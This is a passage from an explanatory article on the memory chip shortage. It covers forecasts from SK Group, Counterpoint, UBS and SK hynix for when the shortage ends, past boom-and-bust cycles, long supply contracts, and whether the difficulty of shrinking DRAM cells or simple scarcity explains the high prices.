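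Other buyers have lost more. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent. Even Samsung's phone business lost money in the quarter when the company made a record overall profit. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand.

### When it might end

Most forecasts put the end in 2028 or around 2030:

| Forecast by | Date | Expected end | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of SK Group | March 2026 | Around 2030 | Tom's Hardware |
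| Counterpoint Research | April 2026 | 2028 | Chee |
| UBS | By June 2026 | Second quarter of 2028 | OhmyNews |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | Through 2030 | Ganglani |

The later dates come from SK hynix, a memory seller whose customers are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices if they expect years of scarcity. In July, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. Knight reports in *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* that the company had just raised about $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States. Still, SK hynix is backing its forecast with at least $30 billion of investment this year. UBS, a bank, also has an interest in the stock market, but the 2028 dates at least match the opening of particular factories.

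Those factories could also produce too much. OhmyNews describes four earlier booms, in 1993 to 1996, 2009 to 2011, 2017 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023. Each time, high prices led manufacturers to build factories, the factories opened at the same time, and prices collapsed. Each cycle took three to four years, so if this one began in 2025, a collapse in 2028 or 2029 would fit the pattern. Wang reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) that investors were already worried about oversupply in July. By late October, SK hynix's shares had lost just over half their mid-year value, largely because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

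People who expect this cycle to be different point mainly to long contracts. OhmyNews reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have reserved 60 to 70 percent of server DDR5 capacity for three to five years. Some of Micron's agreements include minimum prices and cash deposits. But contracts also encourage manufacturers to add capacity, and they protect a manufacturer only as long as its customers can pay. Amazon already spends the equivalent of 94 percent of its operating cash flow on capital investment. If AI revenue falls short of expectations while new factories are opening, contracts will probably delay a fall in prices more than prevent it.

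The shortage therefore seems more likely to end in 2028 than to last beyond 2030, provided that supply from the new factories can keep up with AI spending, but nobody has a reliable forecast of that spending.

### Is physics to blame?

The shortage is worse because DRAM cells have become hard to shrink cheaply. If density still grew by about 59 percent a year, as it did in DRAM's best years, existing factories could easily deliver the 12 percent annual growth that Nikkei says is needed. In the decade before 2024, density grew by only about 7 percent a year, so most additional bits now require more wafers.

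But shrinking had already been slow for years in 2023, when the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory. Demand has changed far more since then than the DRAM cell has. Profits also suggest that buyers are mostly paying for scarcity. If the difficulty of making cells were driving up prices, costs should have risen with them. SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80 percent of its revenue, so costs were 20 percent. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, that would be a cost of just under 40 cents, not far above the 20 to 30 cents for which DRAM used to sell. This estimate is rough, because SK hynix also sells flash and its average price may differ from Counterpoint's.

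Flash has also become scarce, even though manufacturers can still make it denser by adding layers. Its contract prices rose by more than 600 percent between September 2025 and May 2026, compared with nearly 400 percent for DRAM, according to Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%*. The comparison with DRAM is imperfect because some manufacturers converted flash production lines to DRAM.

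The next two years should provide a better test of how far the DRAM cell is to blame for the shortage. TrendForce expects flash to become easier to buy in the second half of 2027, thanks to chips with more layers and new factories, while DRAM stays scarce. Counterpoint expects flash to remain scarce through 2027 (UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*). If flash recovers first and mostly through extra layers, the DRAM cell deserves more of the blame. To check this, analysts would need each manufacturer's wafer count and bits per wafer, since total shipments do not show which has grown.

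The price of DRAM after the new factories open will be the other test. If it falls back towards 30 cents per gigabit with much the same cells as today, the shortage came from too few factories. If it settles well above that while factories have spare capacity and manufacturers' profit margins are back to normal, the cells have become more expensive to make.
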